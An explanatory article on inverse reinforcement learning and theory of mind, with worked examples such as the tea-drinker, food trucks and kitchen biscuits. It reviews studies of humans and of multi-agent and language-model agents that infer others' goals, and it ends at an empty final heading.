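# Inferring goals from agents that model other minds and from agents that respond only to their environment

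## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and from whom?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and a program searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, an observer (a person or a program) watches a demonstrator act and looks for the reward function that best explains the actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the formal problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They meant it for teaching machines skills by demonstration and for finding out what reward a natural system is maximising.

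The method has since been put to practical use on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. It hardly matters there whether the inferred reward is what drivers really want, so long as the routes are good. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that a wrong account of someone's motives is tolerable if the aim is to imitate their behaviour, but not if the aim is to learn their preferences. People's preferences are hard to infer because people respond to what they think others believe, want and feel, as well as to their physical surroundings.

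### Rewards, noisy choices and a worked example

IRL usually describes the demonstrator's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two steps away keeps 81 per cent of its value.

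"Markov" means the model assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Actions can be compared using $Q^*(s,a)$, the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

In the simplest version of the problem, the observer knows every part of the MDP except the reward function and sees a series of states and actions. The observer must also assume something about how the demonstrator chooses. Perfect choice is the obvious assumption, but a single slip by the demonstrator would then rule out the true reward. A more forgiving assumption is the Boltzmann policy, under which better actions are exponentially more likely:

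$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the agent gets closer to always picking the better action. The inverse, $1/\beta$, is called the temperature.

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined this model of choice with Bayes' rule. They argued that a typical IRL problem holds too little information to yield a single answer. Their example is an agent that keeps choosing an action which leads, by chance, to any one of three states. The agent might be after the first state, the second or the third. So the observer should start from a prior $P(R)$ over reward functions and update it on the observed actions $O = (s_1,a_1), \dots, (s_k,a_k)$. With the Boltzmann policy written in,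 the posterior is

$$P(R \mid O) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a_i;R)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s_i,a';R)}}$$

Suppose a woman stops at a drinks counter every morning and takes either tea or coffee. The choice affects nothing later, so $Q^*$ is just the reward of the drink. The observer starts with two equally likely reward functions, one in which tea is worth 1 and coffee 0, and one in which the values are swapped. With $\beta = 1$, a tea lover takes tea with probability $e/(e+1)$, about 0.73, and a coffee lover takes it with probability 0.27. After one morning of tea, the observer's probability that she is a tea lover is 0.73. After three mornings of tea, it is 0.95. If the observer had assumed that she chooses her preferred drink more reliably, with $\beta = 3$, one morning would have been enough to reach 0.95. With $\beta = 0$, the estimate would stay at one half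 however many mornings the observer watched, because both kinds of drinker would choose at random.

The prior can encode knowledge about the task. For a planning problem, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior in which most states have low reward and a few goal states have high reward. In their simulations on random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This result concerns simulated demonstrators whose rewards the experimenters had specified.

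### Why several rewards fit the same behaviour

Watching the woman order on more mornings would show which drink she prefers, but it would never fully determine her rewards. If tea were worth 11 and coffee 10, she would choose exactly as she does with 1 and 0, because the formula depends only on the difference. (Adding a constant doesn't affect her choices here because every choice takes equally long. If an agent can decide when to stop, a bonus for every step gives it a reason to take longer.) A reward of 2 for tea with $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ also produces the same choices as a reward of 1 with $\beta = 1$, so an observer who does not know $\beta$ cannot tell whether she wants tea strongly but chooses carelessly or wants it mildly but chooses carefully.

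A less obvious ambiguity goes by the name of potential shaping. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a whole course of action the added terms cancel, except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. For example, suppose a man walks from home across a square to a bakery, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and his reward function gives him 10 for reaching the bakery and nothing for anything else. If $\Phi$ is 5 at the square and 0 elsewhere, the new reward function gives him 4.5 for reaching the square and 5 for going on to the bakery, and he loses 5 if he turns back home. Both reward functions give the walk from home to the bakery a discounted total of 9. The second describes a man who enjoys the square as well as wanting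 bread, but no walk he could take would show which reward function is his.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that positive scaling and potential shaping of the reward always leave the best policy unchanged, and that any other change may alter it unless more is known about the MDP. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what each kind of demonstrator leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. A Boltzmann policy with a known $\beta$ leaves undetermined only potential shaping and how an action's reward is divided among its chance outcomes, provided that the average stays the same. A perfectly optimal policy leaves much more undetermined, since any change that keeps the best actions best is possible. A noisy demonstrator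 therefore reveals more than a flawless one, because how often she chooses worse actions shows how much worse she considers them. Observed behaviour also gives no information about situations that the demonstrator never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this gap formally for both finite and continuous settings.

Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models of choice, ambiguity in the inferred reward does no harm if the observer uses that reward in the environment where it was learned. They can give no such guarantee for a new environment. For example, if an action leads to two outcomes with equal odds, rewards of 10 and 0 explain its appeal as well as rewards of 5 and 5. But if the first outcome has a nine in ten chance in the new environment, the action is worth 9 under the first pair of rewards and 5 under the second.

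All of this assumes that the observer already knows the demonstrator's model of choice. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that an observer is less able to identify the reward when it also tries to learn how rational the demonstrator is.

### Theory of mind as a kind of IRL

People infer each other's goals all the time, using what psychologists call theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. In a 2019 review, *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, Jara-Ettinger argues that this capacity can be formalised as IRL. On this view, everyone has a rough model of how minds produce behaviour, in which beliefs correspond to the agent's model of the world, desires correspond to the reward function, and people act to get the most reward at the least cost. People can use this model to predict what someone will do, or invert it to infer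 the beliefs and desires behind someone's actions.

Jara-Ettinger opens with the example of a friend who doesn't turn up for coffee. Because the café has a second branch beside her office, she is more likely to be waiting for you there than to have lost track of time. The observer infers her belief about where you were meeting as well as her desire to meet you. This is IRL in a wider sense than Ng and Russell's, whose observer inferred only the reward.

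Jara-Ettinger acknowledges limits to the analogy between inverse reinforcement learning and human theory of mind. A reward function that assigns a number to each state is poorly suited to describing someone who wants coffee only after eating, or who likes coffee with sugar but neither by itself. The models also tend to represent a belief as a probability for every possible state of the world, whereas a person who sees Sally sip old wine from a cup and spit it out infers only the one thing she didn't know. He also suggests that human theory of mind may succeed because it only approximates how people choose. The proposal is best treated as a research programme with good support in simple spatial tasks.

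The phrase "theory of mind" can be confusing because it may refer to the observer or the demonstrator. The observer may reason about the demonstrator's mind, and the demonstrator may reason about other people's minds and act on the result. Either can happen without the other. A psychologist can reason about the mind of a castaway who is alone on an island, and a simple statistical program can analyze the behavior of a diplomat who is working out what the other guests at a reception think.

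*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports the best-known experiment in this line, which studies what observers infer about an agent. Participants watched short animations of a hungry student who leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides the far one. In the key scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants concluded that he wanted Mexican food most and had wrongly expected the Mexican truck to be round the corner, even though that truck never appeared on the screen.

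Baker and colleagues built a model to reproduce such judgements. In the model, the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs by Bayes' rule, and plans a route that weighs the value of each truck against the effort of walking, with Boltzmann noise in his choices. The simulated observer works backwards from the path to compute the probability of each combination of beliefs, desires and percepts. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenarios. In the second, 176 people recruited online could not see the food carts and had to infer their locations from 19 paths. Baker and colleagues compared their model with three simpler rivals. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human judgement, on scenarios not used to fit the models.

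| Model | Desires (exp. 1) | Beliefs (exp. 1) | Cart locations (exp. 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model performs best overall. The model in the second row does poorly on beliefs, as expected, because it assumes the student knows everything and so has no false beliefs. But the crude motion rule did as well as the full model on beliefs in the first experiment. The full model's excellent fit for desires also comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of scenario; within a type, its finer predictions had almost no relation to what people said. The cartoon student has no actual desires, so the study can only measure whether the model agrees with human observers, not whether those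 observers are right. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility that people credit others with more rationality than they have.

The student has beliefs about trucks, but there are no other agents for him to think about. Baker and colleagues left agents who hold beliefs about other agents' beliefs to future research.

### Agents that respond to other minds

An environment-only agent's choices depend on the physical state of the world, not on anyone else's mental state. The food-truck student is one, because his beliefs, right or wrong, are about where things are. A mind-modelling agent's choices also depend on its estimates of what others believe, want or feel. The first has a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ and the second a policy $\pi(a \mid s, m)$, where $m$ stands for those estimates. A change in $m$ can change the action even when $s$ stays the same. For example, the woman at the drinks counter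 may be fetching a cup for a colleague, and may take coffee on the days when he seems tired.

The definition of an MDP allows this. We can count $m$ as part of the state, and the formulas above still hold. But the observer can't see $m$ directly, because it is in the demonstrator's head. If the observer leaves $m$ out of the state, the policy appears to change with what the demonstrator has recently seen and heard, and Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the policy does not change.

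Rawat and Rust point out that dynamic discrete choice, the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions, arrives at the same formula as the Boltzmann policy from a different assumption. It assumes that the agent chooses perfectly but responds to things the researcher cannot see, which the researcher treats as random shocks. Apparent noise in the agent's choices may therefore reflect missing information about the agent's state, such as its estimate of a colleague's mood. But that estimate doesn't fit the assumption of random shocks well, because it follows from events such as a sigh or a sharp email and may influence choices in the same direction for a week.

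Other people's mental states can matter to an agent in at least three ways, which enter the MDP at different places.

The first is prediction. What somebody wants and believes helps predict what she will do, which affects what happens next, so her mental state bears on the transition function. Jara-Ettinger cites robots that infer where pedestrians are heading and adjust their own routes to avoid a collision. Human teams do something similar. *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning* (Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath, 2023) models team members who begin without knowing each other's goals, infer them from behaviour, and adapt. An agent of this kind models minds only to predict actions, so it could ignore the other's mental state if it could see the other's next move directly.

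Sometimes an agent chooses actions for their effect on what an observer will believe, which is called belief-directed planning. The observer's belief is then part of the outcome the agent plans for, so an action can be worth taking even if its physical result is useless. Jara-Ettinger's examples include a robot that chooses, from two equally short paths, the one that reveals its destination sooner, and an agent that detours through a doubtful-looking area to show an observer that the ground is safe.

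Finally, the agent may care about how the other person feels. Her satisfaction or distress is then part of the agent's own reward function, with a positive weight if the agent wants to help her and a negative weight if it wants to hinder her. Unlike the robot avoiding pedestrians, such an agent would care about her state of mind even if she were not about to act.

A single action can fit all of these descriptions. A driver who slows down near a crossing may expect a pedestrian to step out, may want her to see that he has noticed her, or may not want to frighten her. An observer cannot tell which from his speed alone. The observer would learn more by watching him when a railing keeps her off the road, so he does not need to predict her, or when she is facing the other way, so he has nobody to signal to.

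## How does behaviour change when an agent models other minds?

An environment-only agent chooses actions based on the physical state $s$, so its policy is $\pi(a \mid s)$. A mind-modelling agent also uses an estimate $m$ of others' mental states, so its policy is $\pi(a \mid s, m)$, where $(s,m)$ is an augmented state.

Often the extra input makes no difference. Take two agents that face a single choice and always pick the best action they can identify, and suppose that the mind-modelling agent's estimate is always right. The environment-only agent has to settle on one action for all the mental states that might go with $s$, while the mind-modelling agent can pick a different action for each. Their expected rewards are the left and right sides of

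$$\max_a \sum_m P(m \mid s)\,Q(s,m,a) \;\le\; \sum_m P(m \mid s)\,\max_a Q(s,m,a)$$

The right side is never smaller, because the mind-modelling agent could always ignore $m$.

The two agents behave alike if the physical state fixes the mental state. A rival that stands over some food with its eyes open knows where the food is, so a rule about where rivals stand works as well as a rule about what they know. They also behave alike if the mental state does not affect what the agent gets or wants. If there is plenty of food for everyone and the agent doesn't care how the rival feels, the rival's beliefs are irrelevant. (Noisy agents are a little more sensitive. A Boltzmann policy responds to how much better one action is than another, so $m$ can change how often such an agent takes an action even when the best action stays the same.)

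### A worked example with two portions of food

Suppose food worth 4 lies at A and food worth 10 lies at B. A moment ago they were the other way round, and the agent saw somebody swap them. A rival will reach the food first. It goes where it believes the larger portion is and eats whatever it finds there. The agent must choose a place before it can see which way the rival goes, and it gets only what the rival has left:

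| | Rival saw the swap and goes to B | Rival missed the swap and goes to A |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes to A | 4 | 0 |
| Agent goes to B | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the rival saw the swap half the time. An environment-only agent faces the same scene each time, so it needs a single rule. Its best rule is to always go to B, which earns 5 on average, compared with 2 for always going to A. An agent that tracks what the rival saw goes to A when the rival saw the swap and to B when it didn't, and averages 7. It gets the smaller portion half the time, even though it likes the larger one just as much as the environment-only agent does.

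The benefit of tracking depends on how uncertain the rival's knowledge is. If the rival saw the swap with probability $q$, the tracking agent averages $4q + 10(1-q)$, while the environment-only agent averages the larger of $4q$ and $10(1-q)$. The tracking agent's advantage is therefore the smaller of those two numbers. It is zero if the rival always or never sees the swap, and it peaks at about 2.9 when $q$ is 5/7, where the environment-only agent does equally well at either place.

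The tracking also has to be accurate. With $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$ as before, if the agent's guess about what the rival saw is right with probability $p$, always acting on that guess averages $7p$. This is 6.3 when $p$ is 0.9 but only 4.2 when $p$ is 0.6. Going to B every time averages 5, so the break-even point is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent that knew how unreliable its guesses were would avoid the loss by ignoring them below that point and going to B.

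### Beliefs about beliefs

The rival in this example thinks only about food. If it also wondered what the agent was going to do, the agent would need a model of a rival that has a model of the agent. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, gave this problem a general form called the interactive POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state directly. It keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates the belief by Bayes' rule as observations come in. In an interactive POMDP, the belief of agent $i$ covers the other agent, $j$, as well as the physical world. Each interactive state combines a physical state with a model of $j$:

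$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

A simple model of $j$ assigns a fixed probability to each action $j$ might take. A richer model contains $j$'s own beliefs and preferences, and assumes that $j$ acts rationally on them. Since $j$'s beliefs may be about $i$, whose beliefs may be about $j$, the nesting could be infinite, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it at a finite level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the physical world and about level-0 agents, and so on. In the food example, the rival is at level 0 and the agent that tracks it is at level 1. If the rival considered what the agent believed the rival had seen, the rival would be at level 2.

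Updating such a belief takes more computation than in an ordinary POMDP. Agent $i$ has to predict what $j$ would do under each model of $j$ it considers possible, and check those predictions against what it has observed. Then it has to consider what $j$ may have observed in the meantime, and how that would have changed $j$'s belief.

The computation required rises steeply with the level. If the agent considers $M$ models at each level, solving the problem at level $l$ takes about as much work as solving $M^l$ POMDPs. With ten models at each level, that is ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3. Planning exactly over a finite number of steps is PSPACE-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The problem is undecidable over an unlimited number of steps, so no method can solve every case. Models of human drivers usually assume that people reason only one or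 two levels deep.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi tested the framework on a two-agent version of a standard puzzle. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other, and each agent can either listen for growls or open a door. Whenever an agent opens a door, the game places the tiger and the gold again at random, so one agent can make everything the other has heard useless. Modelling the other agent helps when two or three steps are left, but not when only one is left, because nothing the other agent does can then affect a later step. Tracking how the other agent's belief changes helps only when at least three steps are left. With two left, the other agent's first action depends on what it already believes, and its second comes too late to matter.

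Later work approximated the calculation to reduce the computation it required. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) represents a belief by a limited set of sampled guesses, known as particles. Each guess about the other agent contains a sampled guess about that agent's belief, and so on down the levels. This reduces the computation needed to represent nested beliefs, but not the computation needed to search through possible plans, whose number grows quickly with every extra step.

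### Planning, prediction and habit

People do not solve a thousand POMDPs before they speak, and they may not need a model of other minds for much of what they do. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) distinguishes three ways of dealing with other people, using another food-truck example in which Harold wants Lebanese food. He saw the Lebanese truck in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one, and his friend Grace knows this.

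Grace may have a causal model of Harold's mind. In this model, what he saw caused him to believe that the truck is in the north, and this belief, together with his desire for Lebanese food, will cause him to go there. Or she may have a statistical model of which events tend to follow others. If she has often watched Harold at lunchtime, she may have learned that he goes to the last place he saw the truck. Both models correctly predict where Harold will go, so Grace's success does not show that she represents his beliefs.

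The difference matters when Grace wants to change what Harold does. Suppose Harold leaves by the south door only when the truck is in the south. His use of that door predicts where he will go, but urging him through it wouldn't help, because he would walk round the building to the north. With a causal model, Grace can see that she has to change his belief about where the truck is, for example by getting him to look out of the south window.

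Grace can also influence Harold out of habit. If he smiles whenever she uses a certain phrase, and she enjoys his smile, she may start using the phrase more often without thinking about why he likes it. This is model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats actions that were rewarded before without predicting what will follow.

In familiar situations these mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Ho and colleagues' examples suggest which new situations would separate them:

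| New situation | Causal model of minds | Statistical prediction | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harold reaches the north car park and finds his grandmother there | Grace works out his reaction from what he believes and wants | Grace has no similar cases to go on | Grace has no prediction |
| Grace wants to send Harold south | She gets him to look out of the window | She cannot tell a cause, such as the view from the window, from a mere sign, such as the south door | She does whatever worked before, if anything did |
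| A colleague, Luke, must not learn where the truck is | She tells both men that there are free T-shirts in the south, knowing that only Harold wants one | She is unlikely to think of a sequence she has never seen | She has no rewarded action to repeat |
| Grace stops caring whether Harold smiles | She drops the phrase | She still expects the phrase to make him smile | She goes on using the phrase |

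Ho and colleagues expect people to use all three. Planning with a causal model is slow and suffers when people are distracted, so it makes sense to save it for new goals and new obstacles. If Grace had to direct Harold to the truck every day, she would soon do it without planning.

Ho and colleagues define the alternatives rather sharply. Grace could use a statistical model built from her past attempts to influence Harold to see which ones worked, even if the model contained nothing about his mind, but it would be little help with the T-shirts. They list how to diagnose which mechanism a person has used as an open question.

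Habit also complicates the division between the two kinds of agent. Harold's smile is both a social signal and a physical event, but Grace, acting from habit, responds only to the physical event, so she acts on $s$ and not on $m$. Ho and colleagues think habits plausibly account for a large share of the everyday actions by which people influence each other. If they are right, people act as environment-only agents in much of their everyday interaction.

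### An experiment on changing someone's mind

If people have a causal model of minds, they should know what it takes to change someone's behaviour. An action needs both a belief and a desire. To get Anne to go to the post office, you must make sure she believes it is open and has something to send. To stop her going, you need only tell her it is closed or post her parcel for her. In *How to Change a Mind*, Wu, Schulz and Saxe (2024) tested whether people see this asymmetry.

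Participants watched cartoon stories about animals and snacks. In one, a monkey likes grapes but loves bananas, and the bananas are in a basket. The goal is to get the monkey to go to a chair. Putting grapes on the chair makes it believe there is food there, and taking the bananas away makes it want the grapes. In other stories, the animal is already at the target place, and the goal is to make it leave. Participants chose between Bert, who always said that they had to do two things, and Ernie, who always said that one was enough. The table shows how often participants sided with Bert.

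| Participants | To cause an action | To prevent an action |
|---|---|---|
| 80 adults | 89% | 53% |
| 42 children aged 8–10 | 94% | 63% |
| 42 children aged 5–7 | 78% | 74% |

Adults and older children saw the asymmetry. The small difference among the younger children could easily be due to chance. Adults still chose both changes about half the time when one would have been enough. Wu and colleagues consider this reasonable because each change was easy to make and might not work.

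A further experiment made the task easier for another 42 children aged 5 to 7, who only had to predict whether a proposed change would succeed. They expected a single change to be more likely to prevent an action than to cause one. But they did not expect two changes to cause an action more reliably than one change would, so the difficulty children had in the earlier experiment was probably not just in choosing between plans. At four or five, children normally pass the standard test of predicting what someone with a false belief will do. The ability to use beliefs and desires together to change someone's behaviour seems to develop some years later.

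The results fit a causal model of minds, but they don't establish that participants used one. The experimenters always changed the monkey's belief by moving the food. A participant who ignored the monkey's mind and assumed that monkeys go to the best available food would see the same asymmetry. Stories in which Bert and Ernie could influence the monkey only by telling it things, true or false, would be a harder test.

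### Do artificial agents do better with a model of others?

An experimenter can add or remove an artificial agent's model of others and compare the scores, which nobody can do with Grace. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, cites a simulated environment in which agents that acquire theory of mind succeed more often. Recent comparisons have mixed results, and few of them change only the model of others.

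The largest reported gain comes from combat scenarios in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) trained each agent to infer its own goals and beliefs from its own actions, and then to apply the same inference to its teammates. The strongest of the several systems compared with MetaMind was MARIE, which pools information from all the agents during training but does not explicitly infer what they believe or want. The averages over 13 maps are calculated from the published scores.

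| Scenario | MetaMind, win rate | MARIE, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three units against three | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| Three units against four | 77.3% | 71.2% |
| Three units against five | 80.4% | 72.4% |
| Average over 13 maps | 83% | 81% |
| One teammate replaced, 8 maps | 62.7% | 25.9% |

With the teammates they had trained with, the two systems were nearly level, and MARIE was slightly ahead on four of the easier maps. The large difference appeared when Wang and colleagues replaced one agent in each team with an agent from a different training run. The team's unspoken routines no longer worked, but an agent that could infer what the newcomer was trying to do could use that inference instead. Ho and colleagues' account predicts a gain in this situation. However, the two systems differ in much more than theory of mind, and MetaMind had a special procedure for adjusting its inferences to new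 teammates, which may explain some of the 37-point difference.

Familiarity had a similar effect in a simpler simulation described in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025). An agent that simulated its partner's mind collaborated about as well as one that learned from experience without simulating. Once the partners knew each other well, the simulating agent could stop simulating and rely on what it had already worked out.

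Agents built on large language models have so far gained less from explicit predictions about their partners. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, put a simulated human and a robot in a house and gave them shared chores, such as moving plates to the kitchen. A separate copy of a language model planned for each agent, and the two could not talk. The experimenters switched three kinds of help on and off, in every combination, across 1,000 tasks and four language models:

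- seeing what the partner is visibly doing when both are in the same room;
- pooling what the two know about where objects are;
- predicting the partner's next action before choosing one's own.

Every language model wasted less effort when it could see its partner. Pooling knowledge of objects cut completion time by up to 25 per cent, with little change in the success rate. Requiring agents to make predictions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons. It also led them to mention their partners far more often, but this did not help them work together.

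The agents saw only physical facts, such as that the partner was picking up an apple. That may be enough in a shared kitchen, because a partner's visible activity often shows what it will do next. The weakest language model did worst when it received the pooled knowledge without seeing its partner. Objects then appeared in new places for no apparent reason, and the model may not have inferred that its partner had moved them.

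Poor predictions probably explain part of the harm. Even with complete information about the house, the two Llama models in the study named the wrong type of next action more than half the time. As in the food example, an agent that acts on guesses this bad can do worse than one that doesn't guess. The instructions for prediction also described the partner's possible actions, and that extra text may have affected the results separately from the predictions. The four language models were small or inexpensive, and stronger models might predict better.

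Negotiation measures more directly how well such agents infer each other's goals. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 160 negotiations in which two language models bargained over five issues. Each model had a private table of how many points each outcome was worth to it. They reached agreement 96 per cent of the time, but only 0.7 per cent of the deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither side could have gained without a loss to the other. A deal drawn at random from those acceptable to both sides would have been Pareto optimal 1.1 per cent of the time. On one issue both sides always wanted the same outcome, yet they missed it in about three deals out of four. Their deals did capture slightly more of the available value than random deals would have.

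Li and colleagues asked the negotiators which issue mattered most to the other side. The negotiators were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a blind guess. The researchers then gave finished transcripts to a model that had taken no part in the negotiations, along with a points table of its own. The model named a negotiator's top priority correctly 67 per cent of the time when its table matched that negotiator's priorities, but only 52 per cent of the time when it had the opposite table and the same transcript, so its answers partly reflected its own priorities. The study does not compare negotiators with and without a model of the other side, so it cannot show how much correct inferences would have improved the deals.

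Even an accurate model of a partner's knowledge may not help if the agent fails to use it. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) reports tests of language models in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must learn about their own hands from a few permitted hints. The tests used a belief graph, a structured record of what each player knows. On one diagnostic task, models that received the graph in their instructions chose correctly at most 20 per cent of the time. Accuracy reached 100 per cent when a program used the graph to search for good moves and let the model choose only from a shortlist, but the program was then doing most of the reasoning about other minds.

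In full games, scores improved significantly only when the players were given conventions, rising from 2.8 to 6.4 points out of a possible 25. Conventions are agreed rules about how to play and what a hint means. A player who follows one can respond correctly to a hint without working out what her partner was thinking.

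## What goes wrong when the observer leaves other minds out?

An observer that records only the physical scene will misread an agent that responds to other minds. In the food example, an observer that ignored what the rival had seen would struggle to explain why the agent switches between A and B. The size of the error depends on what the observer leaves out and how it collects data.

Take a woman who shares an office kitchen. When she thinks she is alone, she takes the last biscuit 90 per cent of the time. When she thinks someone is watching, she takes it 20 per cent of the time. Suppose that she follows a Boltzmann policy at temperature 1 and that the choice affects nothing later. Dividing the probability of taking by the probability of leaving cancels the sum at the bottom of the Boltzmann formula, so her preference for taking the biscuit is the logarithm of the odds:

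$$Q(\text{take}) - Q(\text{leave}) = \ln \frac{P(\text{take})}{P(\text{leave})}$$

| Occasions the observer uses | How often she takes it | Inferred preference for taking |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks she is alone | 90% | +2.20 |
| She thinks someone is watching | 20% | −1.39 |
| Both, pooled in equal numbers | 55% | +0.20 |

The pooled estimate implies that the woman has almost no preference, although she has a clear one on every occasion. It predicts 55 per cent every time, which is 35 points too low when she thinks she is alone and 35 points too high when she thinks someone is watching.

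The inferred preference also depends on how often she thinks someone is watching, and it turns negative once that is more than about 57 per cent of occasions. A researcher watching her in the kitchen would see only the 20 per cent rate and would conclude that she dislikes biscuits.

### Her belief is the missing variable

Recording whether anyone else is in the kitchen would not be enough to fix this, because the woman responds to whether she believes someone can see her. If a colleague is standing silently behind the pantry door, the woman acts as if she were alone. She may also leave the biscuit because a dummy camera hangs over the counter, although nobody can see her.

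Suppose her belief is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not anyone is there. She then takes the biscuit 34 per cent of the time when someone is present and 76 per cent when nobody is. An observer who sorted the data by presence would infer preferences of −0.66 and +1.15, a gap of about 1.8, which is half the true gap of 3.6. The observer's predictions would be worst when she is mistaken.

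She may also be unsure whether someone is watching. If she thinks the probability is $p$, the simplest model puts her preference for taking the biscuit at $2.20 - 3.58p$, so she would be indifferent when $p$ is about 0.61. An observer could not find that point from any record of who was in the room.

### How the omission shows up in the data

If her belief varies independently of everything in the record, leaving it out makes her choices look noisy. An observer who already knew that the biscuit was worth 2.20 to her could explain the pooled rate of 55 per cent only by setting $\beta$ at about 0.09, as if she barely paid attention to what she was doing. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone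 else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, an observer using standard IRL may conclude that B is the better treatment and that doctors get it wrong a quarter of the time, when in fact they always choose correctly.

If her belief correlates with some physical feature, the observer may infer that she has a preference about that feature. Suppose the biscuits are sometimes in the shared kitchen, where she thinks people can see her, and sometimes in her own office, where she thinks they can't. The observer will infer that she likes biscuits in offices and dislikes them in kitchens. This predicts her choices well until she stays late and finds the kitchen empty. The observer then expects her to take the biscuit 20 per cent of the time, but she takes it 90 per cent of the time.

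A hidden variable causes further problems if it also affects the outcome. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has an example in which the braking of the car in front affects both what a driver does and the distance between the cars. If the record omits that braking, IRL may produce an imitator that drives worse than the human. A colleague's bad mood could be such a variable, since it affects both what the woman says to him and how the conversation goes. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) formalises this kind of variable as one that the demonstrator sees and the learner doesn't, and that enters both the reward function and the transition function. Mental states fit this description imperfectly, because the woman acts only on her estimate of her colleague's mood, while his actual mood affects what happens next.

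If she chooses very reliably, the omission makes her look inconsistent. She might always take the biscuit when she thinks she is alone and never when she thinks someone is watching. Both cases are recorded as the same state, and as Benac and colleagues point out, no policy based on the recorded state alone can match both actions. Some IRL methods deal with such data by inferring several demonstrators with different rewards, or one demonstrator whose goals shift over time. Here they might infer two women, one who loves biscuits and one who avoids them.

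Benac and colleagues instead keep a single reward function and measure how much unrecorded information it would take to make every choice look near-optimal. Their method first fits an ordinary reward function to the record. It then holds that function fixed and, for each episode, looks for the smallest adjustments that make the predictions fit the actions. In their experiments, the adjustments grew as more relevant information was missing, while missing irrelevant information had little effect.

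The method estimates how much information is missing but cannot recover the information itself. It also assumes the demonstrators are competent, so it would treat a doctor's real mistake as a sign of missing information. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that someone who trusted the dataset more than the doctors' judgment could reasonably interpret the same data as evidence of mistakes by the doctors.

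### Why more data of the same kind does not help

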